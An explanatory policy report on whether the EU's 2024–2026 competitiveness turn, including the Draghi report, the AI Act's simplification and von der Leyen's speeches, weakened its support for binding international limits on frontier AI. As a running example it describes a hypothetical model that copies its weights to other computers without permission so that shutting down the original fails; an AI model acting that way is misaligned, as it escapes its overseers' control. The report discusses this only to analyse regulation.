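# The EU's competitiveness turn and its support for binding limits on AI

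## What counts as a binding limit on AI, and who in the EU decides on one?

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 states that share a single market and make common laws for it. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the first legally binding instrument on AI. The competitiveness turn in the EU's economic policy began in September 2024, when growth, investment and lighter rules became leading aims of its AI policy. The turn reached the AI Act in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI" or simplification law, delayed and simplified parts of the Act.

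Those changes concern what companies must do inside the EU. Did the competitiveness turn also make the EU less willing to champion international prohibitions on dangerous frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time? A government's approach to domestic rules doesn't determine its position on international ones. It can cut paperwork for makers of hiring software and still want every country to forbid one dangerous kind of model, or keep strict rules at home and take no interest in a treaty.

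### Four kinds of limit

People who argue about "binding limits on AI" often mean different things, and the differences are easier to see with the example of a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. It would have to gain access to a second machine, transfer its weights (the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and run them there. Switching off the original would then not stop the copy.

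| Limit | Whom it binds | What it would mean for the self-copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Anyone who uses an AI system, or sells it, for the forbidden purpose | Nobody may set a model to copy itself onto other people's computers |
| Provider duty | The company that puts the model on the market | The company must test for self-copying and reduce the risk, and may then sell the model |
| Capability ban | Anyone who builds or releases models | Nobody may train (or, in a weaker version, release) a model that can do this |
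| International prohibition | The states that agree to it | Each state promises not to build such a model and to stop companies on its territory from building one |

Such an international prohibition is often called a "red line". It can contain any of the other limits. For example, states could agree to forbid a use, or to forbid a capability outright.

### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act bans certain uses of AI and places duties on providers. Article 5 of the original text, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), listed eight prohibited practices. They include manipulating people with AI in ways likely to cause significant harm, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Most of the bans cover selling a system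 for the prohibited purpose as well as using it. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Nothing on the list covers a model that copies itself. Lawmakers could add self-copying, but a use ban would suit it badly, because such a ban restricts what people choose to do with a tool, and the main worry is a model that copies itself without any user asking it to.

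Below the prohibited practices come high-risk systems, which a company may sell only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law (such as a medical device or a lift), or if it serves a purpose in one of eight areas that Annex III of the Act lists, among them hiring, credit scoring, border control and policing. Because the category depends on a system's purpose, it mostly doesn't cover the example of self-copying. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common AI agents, systems that plan and call outside tools with little human involvement, to the rules that apply to them. It classes recruitment agents as high-risk. Coding agents may have a terminal and access to cloud servers,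 which are the tools that self-copying requires. Yet the paper finds that they trigger only the Act's transparency article and, in some cases, a separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products.

The rules that do reach the self-copying model are the duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these could cause, and Nannini and colleagues treat the class as the Act's counterpart to "frontier models". The Act presumes that a model belongs to it once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps), and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that falls below the line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting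 the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Providers may show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025.

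The European Commission's online copy of *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among these risks, alongside biological weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. A recital creates no duty by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. Read with the duty to mitigate, this one makes it hard for a provider to argue that it isn't responsible for addressing self-copying.

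A provider that has done all this may sell the model without first getting a licence. If the Commission later finds a problem, it can evaluate the model itself and request that the provider mitigate the problem or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come close to a ban on a single model, but they work case by case and usually after release.

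The Act also has two large exclusions. It does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The second exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale, so how far the duties apply to laboratory work is open to argument.

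### What a capability ban would add

The AI Act contains no capability ban. Its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation only triggers duties, and a company that meets those duties may train a model with a hundred times as much computation.

The closest the EU has come to a binding limit on AI is in the simplification law, which added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the law's recitals, a provider may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". According to the recitals, the prohibitions are not meant to stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate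 images.

Applied to the example, this drafting would forbid releasing a model that testers can reliably get to copy itself, unless adequate safeguards prevent the copying. Building the model would stay legal, whereas a full capability ban would forbid training it at all. The difference is large for self-copying, because a model that can copy itself out of a laboratory can spread without being released.

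### Why a treaty is different

The AI Act applies to foreign companies only if they sell models in the EU or people there use their systems' output. It does not cover a company that trains a self-copying model in another country and never offers it in the EU, even though copies could still spread there. Only an agreement between states would cover that case. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal of September 2025, asked governments for such agreements.

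International texts differ a great deal in force. Golpayegani and colleagues set out the ladder. An EU regulation such as the AI Act binds companies directly, with no further national law. A recommendation, such as those on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, is a political commitment by governments without legal force, even though 193 countries stand behind UNESCO's. A convention binds states, but only once they have ratified it. The EU has signed one on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As of March 2026 none of its signatories had ratified it. (The Council of Europe is a separate human-rights organisation with a wider membership, and not part of the EU.)

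So the EU can have a strict and enforceable AI law and no international prohibition, which was its position when the competitiveness turn began.

### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 113 spread its application over three years:

- **2 February 2025:** the definitions and the prohibited practices.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the supervisory bodies, and most of the rules on penalties.
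- **2 August 2026:** most of the rest, including the high-risk uses in Annex III and the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers.
- **2 August 2027:** high-risk AI inside regulated products. Models already on the market before August 2025 also had until this date to comply.

After the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs to August 2028 instead.

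A rule may also go unenforced after it begins to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under the prohibitions a year after they began to apply, and the power to enforce them was spread among many national bodies.

### Who decides inside the EU

Four institutions matter most. The Commission proposes laws and enforces some of them. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, amend the proposal and must agree on one text. In this procedure the Council normally decides by qualified majority, at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population, so no single government has a veto. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles its day-to-day supervision of general-purpose models.

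The AI Act took more than three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Parliament gave final approval in March 2024, followed by the Council in May.

National authorities enforce the AI Act's prohibitions and most of its high-risk rules. The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can also change parts of the law without new legislation, for instance by adjusting the computation threshold or adding a high-risk use in one of the existing areas, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Adding a prohibited practice requires a new law, as it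 did in 2026. But Article 112 obliges the Commission to assess every year whether the list of prohibitions needs amending, and it could use that review to propose a ban on self-copying models.

### Who speaks and signs abroad

The EU's founding treaties set different rules for foreign policy. The Commission represents the EU on most subjects. But on foreign and security policy, which includes defence and arms control, the High Representative (the EU's chief diplomat) and the President of the European Council (the body in which the heads of state and government meet) represent it.

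The Council must authorise the EU to open talks on an international agreement, to sign it and to conclude it. The Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers a subject on which it makes law. The Council decides by qualified majority except in fields that require unanimity, which include most of foreign and security policy. Where unanimity is required, any one of the 27 governments can block the EU's position, but a government with doubts may abstain and let the others go ahead.

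The vote the EU would need to back a prohibition on self-copying models depends on how negotiators write it. If they wrote it as a safety rule for commercial models, close to what the AI Act already regulates, a qualified majority would probably be enough. If they wrote it mainly as arms control, with military systems included, all 27 member states would have to agree. A prohibition that exempted armies would be much weaker, so the version that offers the most protection is also the hardest for the EU to back as a bloc. Governments guard national security closely, and many would want to sign such a treaty themselves alongside the EU, so each of them would also have to ratify it.

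The EU can speak in the UN General Assembly but cannot vote; each member state has its own vote. A speech by the Commission's president in favour of a global ban therefore shows what the Commission wants but does not commit the member governments. When the EU takes no position, the reason may be that a single government was reluctant to agree on one.

### What would show lower willingness

To say that EU support for binding limits has fallen, we need to compare it with an earlier period, and this report uses the period before September 2024. If the EU had never backed a prohibition on frontier AI by then, its failure to back one later doesn't show a decline in support.

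Changes to the law are the easiest evidence to find and to read too much into. A later deadline for rules on hiring software is almost no evidence of whether the EU would support a treaty on frontier models. Weaker duties for models with systemic risk would count for more, because those duties are the rules that now cover self-copying. It would also count for more if the Commission considered banning a frontier capability in its yearly review of Article 5 and decided against it.

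Votes are good evidence of which governments and parties have changed position only when the votes being compared were on similar questions. A vote to delay parts of the AI Act is poor evidence of how a government or party would vote on an international prohibition.

The wording of international texts is more direct evidence. If EU-backed declarations referred to banning certain systems before the turn, and only to managing risks afterward, that would be a real sign of retreat. But the EU negotiates these texts with others, so a weak final version may reflect what the US or China would accept. Drafts and the EU's own statements, where they exist, are better evidence.

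Silence is the hardest response to judge. It counts against the EU when someone proposed a specific prohibition and the EU said nothing, despite having a seat in the discussions or an invitation to respond, particularly if it had publicly supported similar proposals before.

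## What did the Draghi report say about AI rules, and does the evidence support it?

Much of the economic case for the competitiveness turn comes from *The future of European competitiveness*, better known as the Draghi report. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to write about the EU's economic future, and he published the report on 9 September 2024. Part A sets out a strategy, and Part B covers sectors and policies one at a time.

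The report has no legal force, and the European Commission calls it Draghi's "personal vision". But the Commission also says many of his recommendations went into its political guidelines and von der Leyen's instructions to the new commissioners, and that its January 2025 economic plan builds on his analysis.

If Draghi was right that AI rules hold Europe back, every further limit on AI, perhaps including an international one, starts to look economically harmful. The EU's turn toward competitiveness has a weaker justification if he was wrong, but it could still change what the EU does.

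### How far behind is Europe?

The Draghi report starts with the EU's slower growth relative to the US. Measured at 2015 prices, the gap between their economic output widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Adjusted for price differences between the two economies, the 2023 gap was 12%. The gap per person, with the same adjustment, widened less over the period, from 31% to 34%, because the US population grew faster. Lower productivity in the EU accounts for about 70% of the gap per person.

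Most of the difference in productivity growth between the US and the EU comes from digital technology. When Draghi leaves out computer and electronics manufacturing and the information and communication industries, productivity growth between 2000 and 2019 was 0.8% in the US and 0.6% in the EU, and he considers the true difference close to zero. He adds that this comparison may understate the role of technology, since American banks and professional firms also gained from using it. He worries that Europe missed most of the last digital revolution and could miss the one AI has begun.

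Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* gives these figures. (A foundation model is a large model on which developers build other products.)

| Measure | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of global funding for leading AI start-ups | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Share of foundation models developed since 2017 | not given | 73% | 15% |
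| Share of R&D spending among leading software and internet companies | 7% | 71% | 15% |

The rest of the world, including the EU, accounts for the remaining 12% of foundation models. The investment gap was even wider for the most advanced generative models, with €0.2 billion in the EU against $21.5 billion in the US, according to OECD estimates that Draghi cites in a footnote. Only 11% of European companies had adopted AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030.

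All this is good evidence that the EU is behind, but it doesn't show why. We'd expect low investment if rules frightened investors away, and also if Europe had too little venture capital to begin with.

### What Draghi objected to

Draghi makes two different complaints about the AI Act. The one in Part A comes in a passage on barriers to young technology companies, where he writes that the EU's "regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation". He counts around 100 laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argues that many of these laws prescribe in advance how companies must behave to avert risks that are only potential. His example is the AI Act's computation threshold for systemic risk, which he notes some state-of-the-art models already exceed. He concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply with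 all this regulation.

The threshold is an odd example for that conclusion, because lawmakers meant it to catch state-of-the-art models, and some of them do exceed it. A start-up that trains nothing near that size has no systemic-risk duties. Draghi reports estimates that training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. Safety tests and incident reports probably cost little by comparison. A better objection is that the threshold is fixed while computing gets cheaper, so models well behind the frontier, including European ones, will cross it in time. That is a reason to raise the threshold, which the Commission can do without a new law.

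The figure of 270 regulators is also weak evidence about AI rules, because it has little to do with AI. It appears in Part B's section on telecoms, as a count of the bodies that oversee digital networks across the member states. It may support a fair complaint about telecoms regulation.

Draghi's other complaint, in Part B, is that the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, are complex and risk overlapping or contradicting each other, though he calls their ambitions "commendable". A company that makes hiring software, for instance, has to satisfy the GDPR in how it handles applicants' data and the AI Act in how the system works. National authorities also enforce the GDPR differently. A company that can't tell what the law requires may stay out of a new field, and Draghi fears that European companies will miss early AI innovations for this reason. The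 European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Parliament's in-house research department, also highlights the unclear overlaps between the two laws in its summary of his report.

Draghi is most specific about the GDPR. It lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and some go beyond what the EU requires, a practice known as "gold-plating". Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. The age at which a child can consent to the use of personal data differs from country to country, so an online service for teenagers can't treat the EU as a single market.

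Draghi then writes that the EU faces an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that promote investment. In the same sentence he asks for the lighter rules to come "without lowering consumer standards". These positions are hard to reconcile. Savings from removing duplicate paperwork and making 27 countries apply one law in the same way don't reduce protection, so they involve little trade-off, while savings from dropping safeguards do lower standards. Most of his proposals are of the first kind, but readers who wanted real deregulation could quote the sentence about the trade-off.

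Draghi was blunter in person. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that he criticised the privacy and AI laws most sharply, and quoted him as saying that Europeans were harming themselves with their own legislation.

### What he proposed, and what he left out

Draghi did not propose repealing the AI Act. For AI rules he recommended:

- simpler rules, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and uniform application of the GDPR;
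- removing the overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act;
- coordinating national "sandboxes", schemes in which companies try out new AI systems under a regulator's supervision;
- a fast review of the main AI laws at regular intervals, for example every three years, because technology can quickly make them obsolete.

A regular review could tighten the law as easily as loosen it. Draghi also wanted to stop governments from adding data protection requirements for cloud services beyond those in the GDPR and the AI Act. This proposal treats the Act as the common standard for the EU.

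The rest of his AI programme is about money, computers and data. He wanted the EU to expand its public supercomputers and open them to companies that train AI models. Public centres could give small firms computing time in exchange for shares or royalties, and spend the returns on more capacity. Companies in ten industries, including cars, energy, healthcare and defence, would pool data to train specialised models, with EU funding and protection from antitrust action. He thought it was too late for Europe to build serious challengers to the big American cloud providers, and hoped instead to put AI into industries where Europe is already strong.

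None of this depends on European companies building the most powerful general models, although Draghi does say that the rules shouldn't penalise EU companies "in the development and adoption of frontier AI". He says nothing else about regulating frontier AI in his section on computing and AI. The section doesn't discuss models escaping human control, models helping people to make weapons, or the Act's prohibited practices. The dangers he describes there are economic, above all that Europe comes to depend entirely on foreign models. In Part A he adds the effect on jobs. He cites a survey in which almost 70% of respondents favoured government restrictions on AI to protect jobs, and recommends training as the answer.

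We shouldn't read much into the omission, because von der Leyen asked Draghi for a report on competitiveness and nobody had asked him to comment on a specific ban. Still, the main text of the EU's competitiveness turn contains no argument against prohibiting a dangerous kind of model.

The Draghi report contains the beginnings of an argument for binding international limits on AI. Draghi writes that productive companies can lose out when the global playing field is uneven, and he names "asymmetries in regulation" as one cause. A rule that applies only in Europe creates such an asymmetry, which a prohibition that also bound the US and China would avoid. Someone who accepted his whole diagnosis could therefore oppose a strict rule as EU law and support the same rule as a treaty. They would have to believe that the other countries would comply, because a treaty that only Europeans obeyed would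 bring the disadvantage back.

### The call for a pause in 2025

On 16 September 2025, Draghi spoke at a Commission conference marking the report's first anniversary. Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification* reports that he thought Europe was in an even more difficult position than a year before, and that he blamed the EU's slowness to act as well as trade and geopolitical instability.

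Draghi called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" and asked for a pause while officials assessed its possible drawbacks, according to Kroet and Genovese (2025) of Euronews. The pause would apply only to the high-risk rules. He said it was needed because legal uncertainty was slowing the deployment of AI and raising costs for European firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*). More than 40 European chief executives had already asked for a delay. *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech* (Markeviciute, 2025) lists the pause alongside a deeper reform of the GDPR, an overhaul of telecoms law and a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing.

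Draghi's request did not cover the bans on prohibited practices, which had applied since February 2025, or the duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, which had applied since August. A year earlier, he had cited the computation threshold behind the systemic-risk duties as an example of a law that hampers innovation. Now that those duties applied, his request addressed problems facing hospitals and manufacturers rather than frontier laboratories.

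This fits his industrial plan. If Europe's best chance is AI in medical devices, machines and power grids, the rules on high-risk systems are the most likely to get in the way. The duties on frontier models fall on a handful of developers, most of them foreign.

Draghi's reasoning has a weak point, though, because the high-risk rules weren't due to apply until August 2026, so nobody could have observed their effects on companies in September 2025. Companies could report what they were spending on preparation and whether they had postponed projects, but the effects of the rules themselves could only be forecast. Draghi was asking the EU to delay a law because of harm it might do, although in 2024 he had criticised the EU for treating technology that way. One reasonable argument for the pause is that companies can't recover money they spend complying with a rule that lawmakers later rewrite.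 But people wrongly rejected by hiring software during the pause may also be unable to recover much of what they lose.

### Does regulation explain the gap?

The AI Act can't have caused the gap that Draghi describes. It entered into force less than six weeks before he published his report, and his figures on growth and investment run to 2023. At most, some investors may have held back after the Commission proposed the law in 2021. The GDPR, which dates from 2016, is a more plausible cause, but the gap in output was already widening in 2002.

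The US vice-president, JD Vance, also made this claim, though in less detail, in early 2025, when he told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because its far-reaching digital rules had stifled progress. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts his warning with the work of Anu Bradford, a Columbia Law School professor who has made the fullest opposing argument.

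In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) accepts that Europe is far behind. In her draft of March 2024, six months before Draghi's report, she notes that European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. She denies that strict rules are the reason and points to four other differences.

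The EU's digital market is still fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one country can't easily expand into the next. Capital markets are underdeveloped, so a growing company runs out of local investors. Punitive bankruptcy law discourages the risky ventures that technology giants come from, and Europe has no active policy for attracting skilled immigrants. The US does well on all four, and Bradford argues that these strengths explain its success better than its lax regulation does.

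Draghi's evidence supports Bradford on most of this. European funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds and 40% for Chinese funds. He thinks this is partly because companies that can't grow across a divided market need less money. Between 2008 and 2021, founders in Europe started 147 companies that came to be worth over $1 billion, and 40 of these have since moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US. The EU produces 203 graduates in information and communication technology per million inhabitants, compared with 335 in the US, and loses some of its best people to jobs overseas. Draghi also proposes an EU-wide legal form for start-ups with a common insolvency law, which would partly address Bradford's point about bankruptcy.

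Tech Policy Press also points to political and cultural differences between member states, which it says Draghi neglects. Simplifying the AI Act will not address these differences.

Draghi and Bradford disagree partly over how to classify Europe's fragmented market. Bradford counts it as an alternative to the regulatory explanation, whereas Draghi treats much of it as regulatory burden. Fragmentation is partly a legal problem, because the 27 EU countries have different company law, different taxes and different readings of the GDPR. The claim that regulation holds Europe back can mean that the rules are too strict or that there are too many versions of them, and the evidence for the second claim is much better. A single EU law can reduce the number of versions. Without the AI Act, some member states would probably have written their own AI laws, and a start-up would have had to read several.

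Another problem with the claim that strictness is to blame is that American companies also have to follow EU rules when they sell in the EU, so the rules don't simply favour them over European rivals there. They can still gain indirectly, because a large company can spread compliance costs over more revenue and develop a product at home before adapting it for Europe. But these advantages are unlikely to account for an eight-to-one gap in venture investment.

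Bradford's argument has limits too. She compares whole technology sectors, and at that scale larger causes could easily hide a moderate cost of regulation. Strict rules could therefore have imposed costs on companies even if they didn't create the gap. She also writes mainly about rules on privacy, competition and online content, so her evidence doesn't show how the AI Act's high-risk duties will affect a maker of medical devices.

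### What has anyone measured?

Draghi's best numbers concern the GDPR. He cites compliance costs of up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized companies and up to €10 million for large organisations. These are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to what a typical company pays. He also cites a comparison with similar American companies, in which European companies cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% because of the cost of complying. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that, in his 2025 speech, he said the GDPR alone makes data 20% more expensive for EU firms than for their US peers.

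Comparing European companies with similar companies abroad gives much stronger evidence than a survey, because changes that affect both groups, such as cheaper storage, largely cancel out. The GDPR does seem to have made European companies use less data. It is harder to say whether that is a loss, since one purpose of a privacy law is to stop companies from keeping personal data they don't need. The drop matters for AI to the extent that the missing data would have been used to train useful models, and the percentages don't measure that.

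Draghi's section on computing and AI gives no cost estimate for the AI Act, and his broader evidence of overregulation is weak. He cites a 2023 European Investment Bank survey in which 61% of companies named regulation as an obstacle to long-term investment, but the survey recorded opinions about regulation in general. He also reports that the EU passed around 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the US passed about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions at federal level. About half of the EU acts are delegated and implementing acts, which set out the details of laws. The US figure covers Congress and appears to leave out the equivalent rules from federal agencies. Only 515 of the EU acts went through the ordinary legislative procedure, which produced the AI Act.

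Draghi acknowledges that differences between the two systems prevent a direct comparison. He adds that consultancies and industry associations often supply the estimates of regulatory costs because public bodies have no common method for measuring them. A year later, the Brussels think tank Bruegel found little improvement. Its *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) criticises the Commission for trying to lighten its digital rules without rigorously analysing the expected effects or being open enough about who would gain and lose.

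The cost of the rules may be large even though nobody has measured it, and some critics object more to the rules' design than to their total cost. For example, the Washington think tank ITIF argues in *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) against easier terms for small companies. It says that if a rule is too onerous for them, lawmakers should drop it for large companies as well. ITIF has a point, because Draghi wanted to exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can meet, yet he also lists rules that begin at a certain company size among the reasons European firms stay small.

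For frontier models, ITIF's principle of equal treatment would mean keeping the duty for large and small companies alike, because a model that can copy itself is as dangerous from a company of 30 people as from one of 30,000. The AI Act's threshold already depends on the model's training, not the company's size. ITIF also wanted the AI Office to develop the codes of practice step by step with industry and to require only what is technically feasible. That is sensible for most products, but for frontier models it risks leaving the weakest rules for the dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

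How much a limit costs also depends on where AI's economic benefits come from. Draghi calls building AI into European industry "a critical factor in unlocking higher productivity". If he's right, badly designed rules for hospitals and factories could cost Europe a lot by slowing adoption. A ban on self-copying models would cost far less, because a hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need a model that can copy itself.

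## How did the European Commission's message on AI change in 2025?

Draghi left extreme dangers out of his section on AI, but Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president who asked him for the report, had raised them in public a year before he published it. She quoted a warning about human extinction in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), her yearly speech to the European Parliament on the Commission's plans. Her emphasis was very different in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), which she gave in Paris in February, and in the *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2025).

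| | September 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger she named | Extinction, among "very real threats" | None, though AI "has to be safe" | Dependence on foreign technology |
| What she promised | To get the AI Act adopted and open supercomputers to start-ups | €200 billion of investment and less red tape | Very large computing centres and money for growing companies |
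| What she asked of other countries | A global expert panel and minimum standards | Cooperation to spread AI's benefits | Nothing on AI |

### What she asked for in 2023

In September 2023 von der Leyen told the Parliament that hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts had recently warned that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly.

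She wanted Europe and its partners to lead a new global framework for AI. This included the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating and which she called a blueprint for the whole world. She also proposed an international body of scientists, technology companies and independent experts to report on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments. She hoped companies would follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily until it applied, much as seven American companies had already promised their government that they would follow safety rules. The aim was "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI".

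None of these proposals is an international red line. The IPCC collects evidence and leaves it to governments to agree on limits, so a similar panel for AI could at most have helped governments agree on a prohibition later. Minimum standards could have been binding or voluntary, and von der Leyen didn't say which she meant. She repeated the extinction warning to a parliament but didn't ask anyone to ban a kind of model. Any retreat by the Commission after 2024 was therefore from a fairly modest position.

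She was already pursuing competitiveness as well. In the same speech, she announced that she had asked Draghi for his report and promised proposals to cut companies' reporting duties by 25%. She evidently saw no contradiction between making life easier for companies and worrying about extinction. This suggests that the competitiveness turn did not have to push out that worry, and it makes her later silence harder to explain by competitiveness alone.

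### The Paris speech

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Von der Leyen said there that the two earlier summits in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, had laid the groundwork for AI safety and built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe". She said the Paris summit was "focused on action", by which she meant accelerating AI in Europe.

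Her summary of the earlier summits is odd, because governments' agreement that they want AI to be safe doesn't make a model safe. Nobody had shown at either summit how to keep control of a model more capable than its makers.

Her description of the technology had become more dramatic since 2023. She said that three new generations of ever more powerful models had appeared in just over a year, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within another year. In 2023 she had used the speed of progress as a reason to hurry with guardrails, but in Paris she used it to argue that Europe could still take the lead in the race because "the frontier is constantly moving".

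Von der Leyen thought Europe should focus on using AI in industry, as Draghi also advised. She described a "European brand" of AI based on industrial know-how, cooperation between countries, and open source, which she praised because it can spread quickly. Rapid spread is good for most software, but it would be a serious problem for a dangerous model, because the Commission's power to have a provider recall a model is of little use once anyone can download the weights.

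Von der Leyen defended the AI Act in her speech, describing it as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones, and said that safety is in the interest of business. Then she promised to cut red tape. Bortoletto (2025), reporting on the speech for the news site Eunews, wrote that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". That seems right about the mood but is less accurate about policy, because the US government was attacking Europe's digital rules at the time, while von der Leyen was proposing to keep them in a simpler form.

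### What the €200 billion consists of

Most of the money in the Paris pledge was private. Providers, investors and industry had pledged €150 billion through the European AI Champions Initiative, and von der Leyen said that a new EU scheme, InvestAI, would "top up" this by €50 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) puts the whole €200 billion under the InvestAI name, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. "Mobilise" in the title refers to investment the Commission hopes to bring about.

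She also said that the EU was investing €10 billion in "AI factories", smaller centres built around public supercomputers, and insisted that this was "not a promise" but already happening. In its later plan, the Commission gave €10 billion as the total for supercomputers and AI factories together from 2021 to 2027, so some of the money was part of existing programmes.

### The declaration that the US and UK refused to sign

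The EU and about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The US and the UK refused. Vance, the US vice-president, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

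The signatories wanted to make AI accessible, trustworthy and sustainable, avoid concentrated markets and protect workers. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. The statement doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or extinction. In 2023, many of the same governments and the EU had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

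The EU signed a statement that was weaker on severe risk than the one it had signed 15 months earlier. France set the agenda and dozens of governments had to accept the wording, but von der Leyen's own speech was no stronger on severe risk.

### The Competitiveness Compass and the liability directive

Two weeks before the summit, the Commission had published its five-year economic plan, the Competitiveness Compass. Freshfields' *AI Continent Action plan calls for simplification of EU data rules*, a law firm's commentary, summarises the plan's aims as closing the innovation gap with the US and China, decarbonising the economy and reducing strategic dependencies. In the Compass, the Commission announced the gigafactories and a preference for European suppliers when public bodies buy critical technology. Von der Leyen's Paris speech applied this programme to AI.

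In the same week as the summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue when AI harms them. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when only the company can inspect the system. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission said it saw no prospect of the Parliament and the Council agreeing on the text.

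The decision is hard to reconcile with Draghi's criticism of rules that prescribe behaviour in advance. Liability applies after harm has occurred, and a company that harms nobody pays little for it, so a government that wanted lighter rules without reducing protection could have strengthened it. People can still claim for injury or damaged property under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, but the directive won't help someone unfairly rejected by hiring software.

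The withdrawal is much weaker evidence of the EU's attitude to dangerous frontier models. A lawsuit is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed the developer's assets and there may be nobody left who can sue. People who worry about such models mostly want governments to prevent the harm, and the directive would have helped with that only by making developers more careful.

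### The AI Continent Action Plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published on 9 April, turned the new message into a work programme. The Commission wrote that it wanted the EU to become "a leading AI continent", and grouped its measures under five headings:

- **Computing:** more AI factories, up to five gigafactories, and a new law to speed up the building of data centres.
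- **Data:** a strategy to make more data available, and "Data Labs" that combine data from different sources in fields such as health and energy.
- **Adoption:** an Apply AI Strategy to get more companies and public services to use AI. In 2024 only 13.5% of EU companies did.
- **Skills:** an AI Skills Academy, fellowships, and easier routes into the EU for foreign researchers.
- **Rules:** help with complying with the AI Act, and "possible simplification" of it.

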